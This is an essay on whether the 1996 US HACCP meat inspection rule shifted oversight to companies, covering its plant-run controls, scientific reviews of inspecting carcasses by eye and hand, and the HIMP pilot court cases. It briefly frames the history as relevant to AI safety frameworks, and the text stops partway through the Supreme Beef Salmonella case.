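# Did Mandatory HACCP Hand Food Safety Oversight to the Companies? The Evidence, and What It Means for AI Safety Frameworks

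## What HACCP requires and what its critics say was given away

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) is a food safety method in which a company identifies the hazards in its own process, sets controls at chosen steps, monitors those controls and keeps records. In 1996 the United States made it compulsory for about 6,500 federally inspected and 2,550 state-inspected meat and poultry plants, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FSIS Completes Review of PR/HACCP Systems Final Rule*. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency that inspects meat and poultry, kept its inspectors in the plants but changed much of their work. Companies would write and run the safety controls, and inspectors would check that they worked.

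Inspectors' unions and consumer groups objected that company paperwork was replacing public inspection. FSIS, much of the industry and many scientists answered that inspectors under the old system spent their effort on visible defects and missed the bacteria that make people ill. The argument now also matters for AI, because some laws require developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, which set out which severe risks a developer will test for and what it will do at given levels of risk.

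### Inspection before 1996

The Federal Meat Inspection Act, passed in 1907, and the Poultry Products Inspection Act governed the old system and are still in force. Both require the Secretary of Agriculture to have government inspectors carry out a post-mortem inspection of "the carcasses and parts thereof" for livestock and "the carcass of each bird processed" for poultry. For some ninety years everyone took this to mean organoleptic inspection, by sight, touch and smell. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*, the appeals judge Randolph (2000) described how an inspector stood at a fixed point on the slaughter line and checked the head, organs and exterior of each carcass for tumours, inflammation, parasites and other disease. Clean carcasses got the USDA mark. The inspector condemned unfit ones and sent doubtful livestock carcasses to a veterinarian.

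In 2001, when most slaughter lines still ran this way, about 3,400 inspectors were stationed at 1,300 plants, according to *Food Safety* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In a chicken plant, they stood just past the point where workers open the bird and remove its organs. A hog line had three stations: one inspector cut into and examined the lymph nodes of the head, another examined the organs, and a third checked the whole carcass before it went into the cooler.

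Inspectors and their agency also made many decisions that management makes in other industries. FSIS approved blueprints and equipment before a plant could use them, and its regulations set exact combinations of cooking time and temperature for many products. In the preamble to its new rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), FSIS itself complained that some plants relied on inspectors to find their problems and assumed that whatever passed inspection was fit to sell. Between 1993 and 1995, its reviewers had made unannounced visits to 1,014 plants that already had federal inspectors. More than 60 percent of the deficiencies they recorded concerned sanitation.

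### The 1996 rule

The 1993 outbreak from undercooked Jack in the Box hamburgers prompted the change. It killed four children and sickened 732 other people, according to the National Law Review. FSIS estimated that bacteria in meat and poultry caused up to 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. Raw products, unlike cooked ones, had not been subject to any general standard for harmful bacteria.

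HACCP was a familiar idea by 1996. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences had recommended it, canning regulations already drew on it, and a federal advisory committee on food microbiology had set out its seven principles in 1992. The American Meat Institute, a trade association, had petitioned FSIS to make it mandatory, though small plants worried about the cost.

The rule has four parts:

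- Every plant must write and follow sanitation procedures.
- Slaughter plants must test carcasses for generic *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that is mostly harmless itself but indicates contamination with faeces.
- FSIS tests for *Salmonella* at slaughter plants and at plants that grind raw meat, and holds each plant to a performance standard, a limit on the share of samples that may contain the bacterium.
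- Every plant must analyse its hazards and, where it finds any that are reasonably likely to occur, write and run a HACCP plan.

Sanitation procedures and *E. coli* testing began in January 1997. HACCP followed in January 1998 for plants with 500 or more employees, in January 1999 for smaller plants, and in January 2000 for the very smallest. The *Salmonella* standards took effect on the same dates as HACCP for each group.

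The two kinds of testing differ in legal weight. FSIS published the *E. coli* criteria as a benchmark, so a poor result suggests that a plant may be losing control of faecal contamination but is not by itself a violation. The *Salmonella* standard was meant to be binding. It required each plant to keep contamination below the national baseline for its type of product, and FSIS said it would act against plants that did not. FSIS wrote that neither process control nor performance standards were "sufficient by itself", so any assessment of HACCP as the agency designed it must also consider whether the outside measurement held up.

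### A plan for a chicken plant

FSIS's *A Generic HACCP Model for New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS)* (2021) is a sample plan for a plant that slaughters young chickens. Plants need not copy it, but it is close to what an inspector would expect to find in the file. Here is how each of the seven principles applies to one step, chilling the carcass.

1. Analyse the hazards. Staff draw a flow chart from the arrival of live birds to shipping and ask at each step what could make the food unsafe. Birds arrive with *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* on their feathers, skin and feet and in their guts. At the chilling step the danger is that a carcass cools too slowly and the bacteria multiply.
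2. Identify the critical control points, the steps where the plant can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The model has four, and chilling is the last of them.
3. Set a critical limit, the measurable value that the plant must meet there. Carcasses must reach 45°F (about 7°C) or lower within six hours.
4. Monitor. Once in every production hour, at a random time, a designated employee pushes a thermometer into the thickest part of the breast of ten carcasses.
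5. Correct any deviation. If a bird is too warm, the production supervisor holds everything made since the last acceptable check, finds and removes the cause, brings the step back under control and takes measures against a repeat.
6. Keep records. The employee fills in a chilling form, and the plant also keeps a log of corrective actions and a form for thermometer calibration. Under eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan*, the current text of the regulation, the records must contain the actual values, so a tick in a box is not enough.
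7. Verify. Someone at the plant watches the monitoring employee at work once each slaughter day, a supervisor calibrates the thermometer every week, and the plant reviews the records weekly.

The company does all of this, including the verification. FSIS separately checks that the plan meets the regulation and that the plant is following it. If a plant has no compliant plan, or ignores the one it has, its food may count as adulterated, and adulterated food cannot legally be sold.

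The other three control points in the model are checking carcasses for faeces and signs of blood poisoning, removing faeces from salvaged parts, and applying an acid treatment before chilling. Federal regulation sets the critical limit for visible faeces at zero. The plant chooses the strength of the acid, 600 to 700 parts per million in the model, but it must have scientific evidence that the treatment works and data showing that it can apply the treatment properly on its own line.

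To monitor the zero limit for visible faeces, an employee examines ten birds per line per hour, inside and out. If one carcass in a hundred carried visible faeces, a random check of ten would find at least one such bird about 10 percent of the time, and eight checks over a shift would do so about 55 percent of the time. These checks can reveal a serious problem on a line but cannot establish that each bird is clean, so someone still has to look at every carcass at another point on the line.

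A company has more discretion over the hazard analysis than over the limits. A plant must control only those hazards that are "reasonably likely to occur", which the regulation defines as those a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or reasonably might. The model plan excludes drug residues on the ground that the risk is low and growers follow withdrawal periods for antibiotics. It also excludes bits of wire in gizzards, on the ground that the plant's past checks have found few. Both decisions may well be right, but a hazard that the analysis rules out gets no critical control point, no critical limit and no hourly check, so an error here would leave a gap that even perfect records of later checks could not reveal. To guard against this, FSIS requires the plant to keep its supporting evidence and to validate any routine programme it relies on to keep a hazard unlikely.

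### Who does what

The table sets the old division of work beside the one in the 1996 rule.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examine every carcass | Federal inspector on the line | Federal inspector on the line |
| Decide which hazards need controls | Mostly FSIS, through detailed regulations | The plant, in its hazard analysis |
| Approve the controls | FSIS, in advance, for items such as blueprints and equipment | The plant; FSIS reviews the plan but does not approve it beforehand |
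| Keep the plant clean | The plant, with inspectors directing many corrections | The plant, under its own written procedures; inspectors oversee them |
| Monitor safety steps during production | Inspectors did much of the detecting | Plant employees; inspectors verify |
| Test raw carcasses for generic *E. coli* | No general requirement | The slaughter plant |
| Test raw products against a *Salmonella* limit | No such limit | FSIS |

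The 1996 rule kept federal inspectors examining carcasses. FSIS told commenters that it could not remove them because the statutes require carcass-by-carcass inspection, but added that it would look for changes to their tasks. It then started a pilot, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), in which plant employees sort carcasses before federal inspectors examine them. FSIS's *An Overview of the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project* explains that, at the start, plants were working under HACCP but HACCP inspection did not apply to the slaughter process. Much of the anger at "HACCP" is really about the pilot and the rules that grew out of it.

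Two other features of the 1996 rule mattered to critics. FSIS declined to approve plans in advance, reasoning that approval would make the government responsible for them again. Instead, its staff check at start-up that a plan follows the seven principles, and special teams later review the science in more depth. A new plant may also open before validating its plan and has 90 days to validate it, because it cannot collect production data until it is operating.

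Each company keeps its own HACCP plan and daily logs. Inspectors may read and copy them, but a plant does not ordinarily send them to FSIS. FSIS pointed out that it would therefore not normally hold documents that the public could request under the Freedom of Information Act, and that some plans would count as trade secrets anyway. To judge a particular plan, an outsider has to rely largely on what FSIS reports about it.

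### Management-based regulation

Scholars of regulation call this arrangement "management-based". *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulations by the stage of a firm's activity at which government intervenes: planning, acting or producing outputs. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or steps a firm must use. Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method open. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage, requiring firms to analyse their own risks and write internal rules that serve a public goal. HACCP is one of the paper's three main cases, alongside chemical accident prevention and pollution prevention.

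The history of the 1996 rule includes all three types. FSIS first proposed a technology requirement, that every slaughter plant use at least one antimicrobial treatment, but dropped it after commenters said that a plant running HACCP should choose its own controls. The *Salmonella* limit is a performance standard. The HACCP plan is the management-based part, which the critics mainly have in mind.

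Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation can work well when firms differ greatly and their results are hard for government to measure. Meat plants meet both conditions. A slaughterhouse with thousands of workers has little in common with a sausage maker with six, and nobody can test every carcass for bacteria. Managers also know their own process better than any official does, and they may take rules more seriously if they wrote them. But the same difficulty in measuring results makes it hard to tell when the regulation is failing. Regulators have to judge the quality of a firm's management instead, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as good management is ambiguous.

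In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash later described government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether they do it adequately. HACCP's critics doubt that government kept that power in practice. Few of them object to companies having safety plans.

### Four claims

The complaint that HACCP handed oversight to the companies combines four claims that need different evidence. Some can be true while others are false. For example, plant employees might take over an inspector's task and do it better, or food might become safer for reasons unrelated to inspection while enforcement weakened.

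**Company employees now examine the product.** A group of federal inspectors, their union (the American Federation of Government Employees) and the Community Nutrition Institute, a consumer group, made this claim in a lawsuit over the pilot. They sought to stop USDA from authorising anything other than inspection of each carcass by a federal inspector. The government answered that an inspector who watches a plant employee examine a carcass has himself inspected it. In USDA's own description of the pilot, employees make the first decision on each carcass, so the facts of what happens on the line are largely settled. The dispute is over whether the law allows this and whether it does harm.

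**Inspectors check records instead of food.** About 2,000 people who commented on the proposed rule insisted that HACCP must not replace carcass-by-carcass inspection, and others warned that companies could falsify the records the new system would depend on. Some who raised this concern wanted legal protection for plant workers who reported falsification. FSIS replied that the meat and poultry acts gave it no power to grant such protection, that falsifying records was a federal crime, and that inspectors in the plant every day would notice when the records didn't match what happened on the production line. Whether they would notice depends on how much time they spend watching the line. The rule lists direct observation and product sampling among their tasks, along with reviewing records, but doesn't specify how much of each they must do.

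**Critics say the agency cannot or does not act against bad plans.** Commenters in 1995 asked for stronger powers, including civil fines, and FSIS answered that new authority would help in some areas but that it could enforce HACCP without it. It has the legal power to stop a line, hold product, or suspend inspection, which closes a plant because no plant may sell meat without inspection. GAO later found that USDA had let plants with repeated noncompliance records, the forms on which inspectors document a breach, stay in the pilot. USDA replied that it could deal satisfactorily with the problems the auditors had raised. A gap in the law calls for a different remedy from an agency's failure to use its powers, so "cannot" and "does not" are separate charges.

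**Critics say food became less safe.** Many commenters in 1995 expected fewer inspectors and worse inspection, and some argued that only trained federal staff could reliably detect animals with diseases that people can catch. In 2001, GAO more cautiously criticized the pilot, saying its data did not conclusively show that the new inspection was at least equal to the old. This lack of proof about the pilot does not show that HACCP made meat more dangerous. Elsa Murano, the USDA under secretary for food safety, defended the 1996 rule in a January 2002 speech, which appears in FSIS's *HACCP-Based-Inspection Models Project*. She said that *Salmonella* had fallen in every product category since the rule took effect, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention thought the rule was a likely reason for a fall in foodborne illness. Her figures compare the years before and after the rule,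 which changed several things at once, so even if the rule caused the whole improvement, they cannot separate the effect of company-written plans from that of the government's own *Salmonella* testing.

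## The scientific case against inspecting carcasses by eye and hand

The bacteria in meat that most often make people ill usually do no visible harm to the animals that carry them. Healthy chickens carry *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, and healthy cattle carry *E. coli* O157:H7, the strain in the Jack in the Box hamburgers. Slaughter spreads these bacteria from the gut and skin onto the meat, where an inspector cannot see, feel or smell them.

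A carcass can therefore look clean and be heavily contaminated. Brito, Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Microbiological Quality and Presence of Salmonella spp. in Broiler Carcasses*, rinsed 30 clean-looking chickens in a slaughterhouse just after a machine had removed their organs. A typical bird had about 5,500 *E. coli* per gram, and 13 of the 30 had *Salmonella*. The *Salmonella* test took 66 hours of incubation, so a plant could not use it to sort birds on a moving line. Such tests can only show afterwards whether the plant's process is keeping bacteria down.

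Inspection by eye and hand made more sense in the 1890s, when tuberculosis and parasites in meat were common. Farmers and veterinarians have since controlled those diseases in many countries. Australia declared itself free of cattle tuberculosis in 1997, and a 2008 survey of 493,316 cattle there found no tapeworm cysts, according to *Lessons Learned and Outcomes from Risk-Based Modernisation of Post-Mortem Inspection* (Pointon, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2024).

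### What expert reviews concluded

In the 1980s FSIS asked the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to examine the scientific basis of inspection. A first committee reported in 1985 that it could not tell from existing data whether inspection protected public health. A second committee covered chickens in *Poultry Inspection* (1987). At the time, an inspector had two or three seconds to look over each bird, run a hand down a leg to check for bone disease, feel the liver and decide what to do with the carcass.

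The second committee wrote in *Conclusions and Recommendations* that this routine gave little opportunity to detect or control the most serious risks from chicken. It thought the weight of the evidence showed that inspection could not protect people effectively against harmful microbes, though it did not say that inspection had no health benefit. Its *Executive Summary* cited studies linking about 48 percent of *Campylobacter* infections to chicken. The committee advised FSIS to monitor the critical control points where bacteria get onto birds, preferably within a HACCP programme, and to stop centring its work on bird-by-bird inspection. It based these judgements on existing literature and did not run a trial comparing inspection systems.

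The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, reached a similar view about pigs, using more data. Its *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection* (2011) rated how far inspection reduced the risk to people from 13 hazards in pork. EFSA's experts saw a clear benefit only for *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm that inspectors find with a laboratory test. They saw some benefit against one tapeworm, a questionable benefit against the group of bacteria that includes the one causing tuberculosis, and none against the other ten hazards, including *Salmonella*, *Campylobacter* and disease-causing *E. coli*.

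In Danish records for 20.6 million pigs slaughtered in 2005, inspectors instead reported chronic pleuritis, a lasting inflammation of the membranes around the lungs, in about 28 percent of the pigs and abscesses in about 5 percent. EFSA judged that the vast majority of the conditions in these records posed no risk to people through food.

Controlling bacteria directly looked much more promising. EFSA cited a risk assessment estimating that a 99 percent cut in *Salmonella* on contaminated carcasses would prevent 60 to 80 percent of the human cases caused by pork. EFSA added that industry, working outside the official inspection system, had started most of the successful measures against bacteria, such as decontaminating carcasses and classifying herds by infection. This is probably the best argument for giving companies more responsibility, since they control the equipment and buy the animals.

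In EFSA's companion opinion on poultry, Bøtner, Broom and colleagues (2012) went further, concluding that visual inspection detected none of the main hazards they identified (*Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and bacteria carrying certain genes for antibiotic resistance). They proposed replacing visual inspection with targets for bacteria on the carcass and checks on the company's hygiene management.

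### Bacteria spread by hands and knives

Inspectors can also spread the bacteria they fail to see. Under the traditional system they cut open lymph nodes in pigs' heads, and EFSA warned that cutting even a normal-looking node can spread *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*, another gut bacterium, over the carcass and possibly to other carcasses. It recommended that inspectors stop feeling and cutting pig carcasses in routine slaughter, and that suspect carcasses be taken off the line for closer examination. The European Union has since made visual-only inspection the norm for pigs. But according to *Adding value to food chain information*, batches with many lesions still need closer inspection on a slower line.

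In two large Australian pig plants, 14 percent of inspectors' hands tested positive for *Salmonella* during routine work. Pointon and colleagues also modelled the effect of cutting into the lymph nodes in the head. They estimated that for every *Salmonella*-infected abscess an inspector found this way, 214 carcasses were potentially contaminated. They did not estimate how many people would fall ill as a result, and they noted that inspection generally adds few bacteria to the total.

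Inspectors who only look at carcasses miss slightly more abnormalities than those who also cut and feel them. The Australian studies commonly found one extra missed abnormality per 1,000 to 10,000 carcasses. Across the country's 5.6 million pigs a year, that would mean roughly 560 to 5,600 more missed abnormalities, most of which would affect quality, not safety. Industry started the Australian review, and some of its authors work for meat companies or trade bodies, but regulators accepted its evidence and ended routine cutting and feeling of carcasses from commercially reared pigs in July 2023. Twelve years earlier, EFSA had reached the same conclusion about cutting.

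This is a good argument against touching carcasses, but it applies to anyone who touches them, including plant employees who take over the task from inspectors. Pointon and colleagues mention that 9.3 percent of meat handlers in Portuguese slaughterhouses tested positive for *Salmonella*.

### What inspectors do catch

Septicaemia, an infection of the blood, is one visible condition that may matter for safety. EFSA lists *Salmonella* and the anthrax bacterium among its causes in pigs. Inspectors cannot tell by eye which organism caused it, so they normally condemn every carcass with suspicious signs. Most animals with septicaemia should be noticed on the farm or before slaughter, but when it starts from an abscess it can be mild enough to show only when the carcass is open.

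Abscesses themselves are mostly a quality problem. The bacteria inside them seldom infect people through food, and Danish inspectors condemned only about 0.2 percent of pigs for abscesses. Consumers still don't want abscesses in their meat, and they usually can't tell when a processed product came from a diseased animal.

Inspection also protects livestock. EFSA cited Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak to show why disease surveillance depends on inspection. Bøtner and colleagues concluded that if visual inspection of poultry ended, better information from farms could replace only some of the lost information on animal health and welfare.

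Visible faeces matter most to the American dispute. Gut contents are a main source of bacteria on meat. When GAO reviewed US inspection in 2001, it counted faeces as a safety defect, unlike feathers and bruises. The 1987 committee called preventing faecal contamination the most important part of sanitary slaughter. It is less clear whether a soiled bird is more dangerous than a clean-looking one.

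Brito and colleagues compared their 30 clean-looking birds with 30 that had visible gut contents on them. The soiled birds had about nine times as many *E. coli* per gram, but only 10 of them carried *Salmonella*, compared with 13 of the clean-looking birds. With samples this small, the true *Salmonella* rate on soiled birds could be anywhere from about 34 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than on clean-looking ones. An earlier study they cite also found no difference in *Salmonella*.

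*Campylobacter* may behave differently. Libera, Lipman and Berends (2023), in *Small Contaminations on Broiler Carcasses Are More a Quality Matter*, cite research that found *C. jejuni* on 58.8 percent of visibly soiled birds and 17.6 percent of clean-looking ones, although average counts did not differ significantly. Their computer simulation suggests that a small spot of dirt usually adds less than 1 percent to the bacteria already on a carcass, but that a small spot of faeces has about an 18 percent chance of at least tripling the *E. coli* count. The Dutch poultry processors' association requested the study, which covers only small spots and so is weak evidence about birds smeared with faeces.

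These results are consistent with each other if bacteria spread easily between birds. Scalding tanks, plucking machines and workers' hands can carry bacteria from one bird to many others, so a clean-looking carcass may have bacteria from another bird's gut. Visible faeces would then be a poor guide to which birds are unsafe, but a line with many soiled birds could still have a gutting problem that the plant ought to fix. Libera and colleagues note that the share of visibly soiled carcasses differs significantly between plants with different levels of compliance. Counting soiled birds may therefore be useful even where removing each one does little for safety.

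Ordinary cameras with image-recognition software could check every bird for dirt without tiring or touching it, but like human inspectors, they could not detect *Salmonella* on clean skin.

### Who should do the looking

Poor detection of bacteria is a reason to add bacterial testing, but it does not show that company employees should replace federal inspectors. The Academy's first committee treated whether they should as a separate question.

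In 1985, more than a decade before HACCP became compulsory in meat plants, FSIS tested a system in which five trained and certified company employees inspected the birds on each line. One federal inspector set the standard, and a computer set off lights and alarms when an employee's decisions differed too much from his. A second federal inspector watched the finished birds go by at 182 a minute, and FSIS claimed that this satisfied the legal duty to inspect each bird. The 1985 committee declined to recommend this kind of shared inspection, writing that "no such change should be recommended until a detailed risk analysis" had compared the two approaches and shown that public health would not suffer.

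The 1987 committee wanted FSIS to prepare to move away from inspecting every bird, and proposed that the government take samples instead. A random number generator, independent of the plant's own quality control, would pick perhaps one bird in 500 or one in 5,000 for a much more thorough examination. Plant staff could influence how many birds it picked but not which ones. Some of those birds would then be tested for bacteria and chemical residues at the plant, and a few of these would go to a central laboratory. The committee expected plants to run their own inspection and thought that a company with excellent controls and a long clean record might one day skip the first examination. Until then, it wanted federal sampling partly to keep the plants' inspection from deteriorating.

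Inspectors and consumer groups had objected to changes in inspection, particularly faster lines, since before the 1985 trial. Their case for trained federal staff does not rebut the microbiological argument, because trained inspectors cannot see *Salmonella* either, but inspectors can spot conditions that a *Salmonella* test cannot detect, such as septicaemia. In *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat*, critics of HACCP also argued that the new bacterial testing was flawed and that the system had weakened inspection.

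Regulators answered that they had too few people to examine every carcass and also do more useful work. In 1994 GAO complained that examining nearly 7 billion animals a year, and visiting 5,900 processing plants at least once every shift, took staff away from higher risks. The scale of the task supports this. Inspectors examined 4.7 billion birds in fiscal year 1984. At two to three seconds each, that comes to between 2.6 and 3.9 million hours, or a full year's work for roughly 1,300 to 2,000 people. Examining one bird in 500 for a whole minute would take about 80 people. USDA later argued in *Full Disclosure* (2013) that inspectors in its pilot plants checked for faeces four times as often as those elsewhere, and that extending the system would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year.

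But Congress could also have solved the staff shortage by paying for more inspectors. Critics have some reason for suspicion. The National Research Council recorded in 1987 that FSIS was under pressure to justify its costs and had made carcass inspection its main target for savings because it took the most labour.

These reviews contain little direct evidence on how well employees do the job. In the Australian work, experienced slaughter workers detected about 90 percent of pigs with pleurisy, the inflammation that was so common in Denmark. But pleurisy has no connection with foodborne illness, and government inspectors still judged the carcasses afterwards. Employees may also face pressure that inspectors don't, because every condemned carcass costs their employer money. Companies do have reasons to be careful, and the 1987 committee mentioned brand names and the risk of lawsuits. Those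 reasons are probably stronger for a bruise that a customer can see than for an infection that nobody traces to a particular chicken.

If looking at carcasses does little for safety, then having company employees do it may do little harm, even if they are somewhat worse at it than inspectors. The gain from this change depends on what inspectors do with the time they save, and on someone still catching the few visible conditions that matter. Microbiological evidence was not enough to settle either point, and US law made it difficult to test the alternatives fully. The 1987 committee had deliberately set legal constraints aside, but FSIS could not, and in 2001 GAO was again urging Congress to give USDA clear authority to change its inspection system.

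## What courts said the government may not delegate

In 1998 the inspectors' union and its allies sued to stop HIMP, the pilot in which plant employees sort carcasses. Over the next four years, a district court and an appeals court in Washington each ruled on the case twice. The rulings required a federal inspector to personally examine every carcass but allowed plant employees to remove bad ones first. In a separate case, the appeals court that covers Texas held that USDA could not close a beef grinder for failing *Salmonella* tests, which weakened the one part of the 1996 rule that held plants to a measured result.

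### The pilot as FSIS first designed it

FSIS's 1998 plan took inspectors off their fixed positions on the slaughter line and left all carcass sorting to plant employees. Randolph recounted in *Glickman* that employees would start by handling defects that a knife can trim away, then diseases that condemn a whole carcass, and eventually every task of slaughter control. Federal inspectors would only watch the employees work, which FSIS called oversight, and examine random samples of the carcasses that employees had passed, which it called verification. According to FSIS, the inspectors carried two-way radios, and those on oversight went wherever on the line they saw trouble.

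FSIS also wanted plants to stop relying on inspectors to find bad carcasses. Under the pilot, FSIS would judge whether a plant's system was keeping unfit meat out and, if it was, treat the plant's meat as fit to sell. Federal employees would not have to judge individual carcasses, and this was the central issue in the lawsuit.

Testing began in three plants in September 1999. That month, District Judge Lamberth ruled for the government. He held that the word "inspection" in the meat and poultry acts did not require a direct, physical examination of each carcass, so the Secretary of Agriculture could choose the method. He relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

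### Why watching employees was not enough

The appeals court reversed him on 30 June 2000, in an opinion Randolph wrote for all three judges. Both acts require the Secretary to have the inspection made "by inspectors", and the poultry act defines an inspector as an employee or official of the federal government or a state. Both acts also specify that inspectors must inspect the carcass.

The argument was mostly about the word "inspection". Neither act defines it, so the government argued that it could adopt a new meaning after ninety years. Randolph replied that a word is not ambiguous just because it is undefined. It has its ordinary meaning, and in ordinary use a person can observe something without inspecting it. A commander may observe his troops, or a foreman may observe widgets on an assembly line, without giving them the close attention and critical appraisal that the acts require.

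For the same reason, the court rejected the government's fallback argument that an inspector watching the employees would necessarily see every carcass. By that logic, Randolph wrote, baseball umpires would count as pitchers, since they watch every throw closely. The acts made federal inspectors responsible for deciding whether each carcass was adulterated. In the pilot, to the extent that they inspected anything systematically, they were "inspecting people not carcasses".

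The court's ruling did not depend on whether the pilot made chicken safer. In July 2000 the head of FSIS, Thomas Billy, published preliminary figures showing fewer defects in the pilot plants and insisted, "We are not standing on the sidelines watching others play the game." Even if his figures were right, the pilot was unlawful, because the acts specify who must examine the carcass and make no exception for a method that works better.

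On the same reading, the National Research Council's 1987 proposal to replace bird-by-bird inspection with random federal sampling would almost certainly also have been illegal without new legislation.

### One inspector back on the line

The union returned to the district court on 25 August to ask it to halt the pilot. Six days later FSIS announced a new design. In chicken plants, a carcass inspector would stand at a fixed point just before the chiller, after employees had gutted, sorted, washed and trimmed the birds. A verification inspector would still move about, taking samples and checking records. Hog plants would have carcass inspectors at up to three points, so that a federal employee saw each head, each set of organs and each carcass. This difference matches the wording of the acts, since the meat act covers carcasses "and parts thereof" while the poultry act mentions only the carcass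 of each bird.

FSIS set out the three arrangements for chickens side by side at its press briefing:

| | Traditional inspection | Original pilot | Revised pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first removes birds with whole-carcass disease | Federal inspectors | Plant employees | Plant employees |
| Who trims bruises, sores and other local defects | Plant employees | Plant employees | Plant employees |
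| Federal inspectors fixed on the line | Yes | None | One, just before the chiller |
| Ten-bird checks for faeces or other food safety defects | Twice a shift | Eight times a shift | Eight times a shift |

The redesign did not change the employees' work. Billy said that FSIS had added the fixed inspector to meet the appeals court's interpretation of the acts. He offered no evidence that this would make the meat safer than under the original pilot, and he was still praising that pilot's results. USDA planned to make the change quickly. Two of the eleven poultry plants were to switch on 18 September 2000, and the last of the fourteen poultry and hog plants by 6 November. Randolph (2002), in *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman*, noted that USDA made the change without a new rulemaking and that the only full written description of it was a sworn declaration by the project manager,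 Michael Grasso.

The union objected that employees were still making the first decision on every carcass. The appeals court's opinion gave it strong support, stating that handing carcass inspection over to plant employees broke the "clear mandates" of both acts. In January 2001 Lamberth declared the original pilot illegal and the revised one lawful. He read the appeals court as having objected to inspectors who only watched. He thought a ban on all delegation would be absurd, because an employee who saw a maggot-infested carcass would have to leave it on the line and hope that the inspector noticed.

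This seems right but incomplete. Rejecting too many carcasses only costs the company money. Consumers are at risk when employees let bad carcasses through, or trim away visible signs of disease before the inspector judges the carcass. A carcass inspector can, at least in principle, catch the bad carcasses, but is poorly placed to notice what employees have already cut away. Opponents of the 2019 swine rule later made this argument in court and lost.

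The union also argued that glancing at a carcass did not count as inspecting it. Its witnesses said that carcass inspectors stood about four feet from the line, sometimes as much as ten, that lines ran at up to 215 birds a minute, and that inspectors could not stop the line when they saw a defect. USDA denied much of this. Lamberth said he did not need to decide who was right, because Congress had not specified line speeds or whether anyone must examine a chicken's urinary system, which the union thought essential to diagnosis. The agency could decide these details as long as its choices were reasonable. He wrote that courts should not try to evaluate an inspection system in such technical detail.

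At 215 birds a minute, a lone inspector has about 0.28 seconds for each bird, compared with the two or three seconds chicken inspectors had in 1987. Lamberth's order barely addresses the empirical question of whether inspectors miss anything that matters to health in the shorter time. He cited Grasso's testimony, which the union had not rebutted, that the only virus an inspector could detect in the organs was one that people cannot catch. That is some evidence about viruses, but it does not cover bacterial infections such as septicaemia.

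### The 2002 ruling and the "token" inspector

The union, AFGE, appealed, arguing that consumers are best protected when federal inspectors do the inspecting. Randolph also wrote the appeals court's second opinion, in March 2002, sitting with two different judges. He said that a statute can be clear on one question and unclear on another, and used the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a law that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The meat and poultry acts had been clear on whether inspectors could watch employees instead of carcasses. Now that inspectors were examining carcasses, the question was whether they were doing it properly.

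*American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002, FindLaw) upheld the revised pilot because federal inspectors personally examined each carcass leaving the slaughter line. In its ruling on the swine rule, *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the *Veneman* passage that allowed sorting, under which the Federal Meat Inspection Act does not forbid plant employees from "removing some adulterated carcasses before they get to FSIS inspectors".

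Randolph cautioned that the pilot was an experiment, and that a court might view the program differently if USDA made it permanent through a new regulation. AFGE's *Court okays pilot food inspection model for now* (2002) emphasized this caution. In it, the union's president said that USDA might have won this case but had been warned that it might not prevail in the end.

The two courts that approved the revised pilot also used different legal tests. Lamberth deferred to USDA under *Chevron*. The appeals court gave the pilot no more status than an opinion letter and applied *Skidmore*, a weaker test from 1944 that lets judges draw on an agency's experience without binding them to its view. The Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in 2024, and Jacobi and Mickel (2025) argue in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* that *Skidmore* now has the central role. The appeals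 court's 2002 reasoning has therefore probably held up better than Lamberth's, though he reached the same result.

Critics thought USDA had satisfied the letter of the law and little else. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Court Ruling on New Meat Inspection Program Is Huge Setback* (2001), called the carcass inspector a "token government inspector" who watched tens of thousands of birds pass each day. Felicia Nestor of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, said in the same release that this inspector saw only the backs of the birds, while her group's preliminary analysis had found most faecal contamination inside. The verification inspector did take birds off the line, but only 80 per shift, in eight checks of ten birds each.

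Public Citizen overstated the ruling when it said that slaughterhouses could now inspect their own meat, since the order required a federal inspector to examine every carcass. Its claim that little had changed was better supported. USDA lost the first appeal, then prevailed after putting one inspector at the end of each chicken line, while employees kept sorting the carcasses.

But inspecting carcasses more slowly and closely by eye would not have found *Salmonella* either, and judges could enforce the duty to examine each carcass without considering whether that duty still protected anyone. Public oversight of bacteria depended on the government's own tests.

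### Supreme Beef and the *Salmonella* standard

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that produced ground beef, began operating under a HACCP plan in June 1998, and FSIS started testing its product that November. According to the district court's May 2000 ruling in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*, FSIS took 53 samples, and a plant failed if more than five contained *Salmonella*. After one failure the plant had to take immediate action, and after a second it had to reassess its HACCP plan. A third consecutive failure counted as proof that the plan was inadequate and the plant insanitary, and FSIS would close the plant by suspending inspection.

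The limit for ground beef was 7.5 percent. If the samples were independent, a plant exactly at that limit would fail a set of 53 by chance about 20 percent of the time, but three sets in a row less than 1 percent of the time. So the three-strikes rule reasonably protected plants from being closed by chance.

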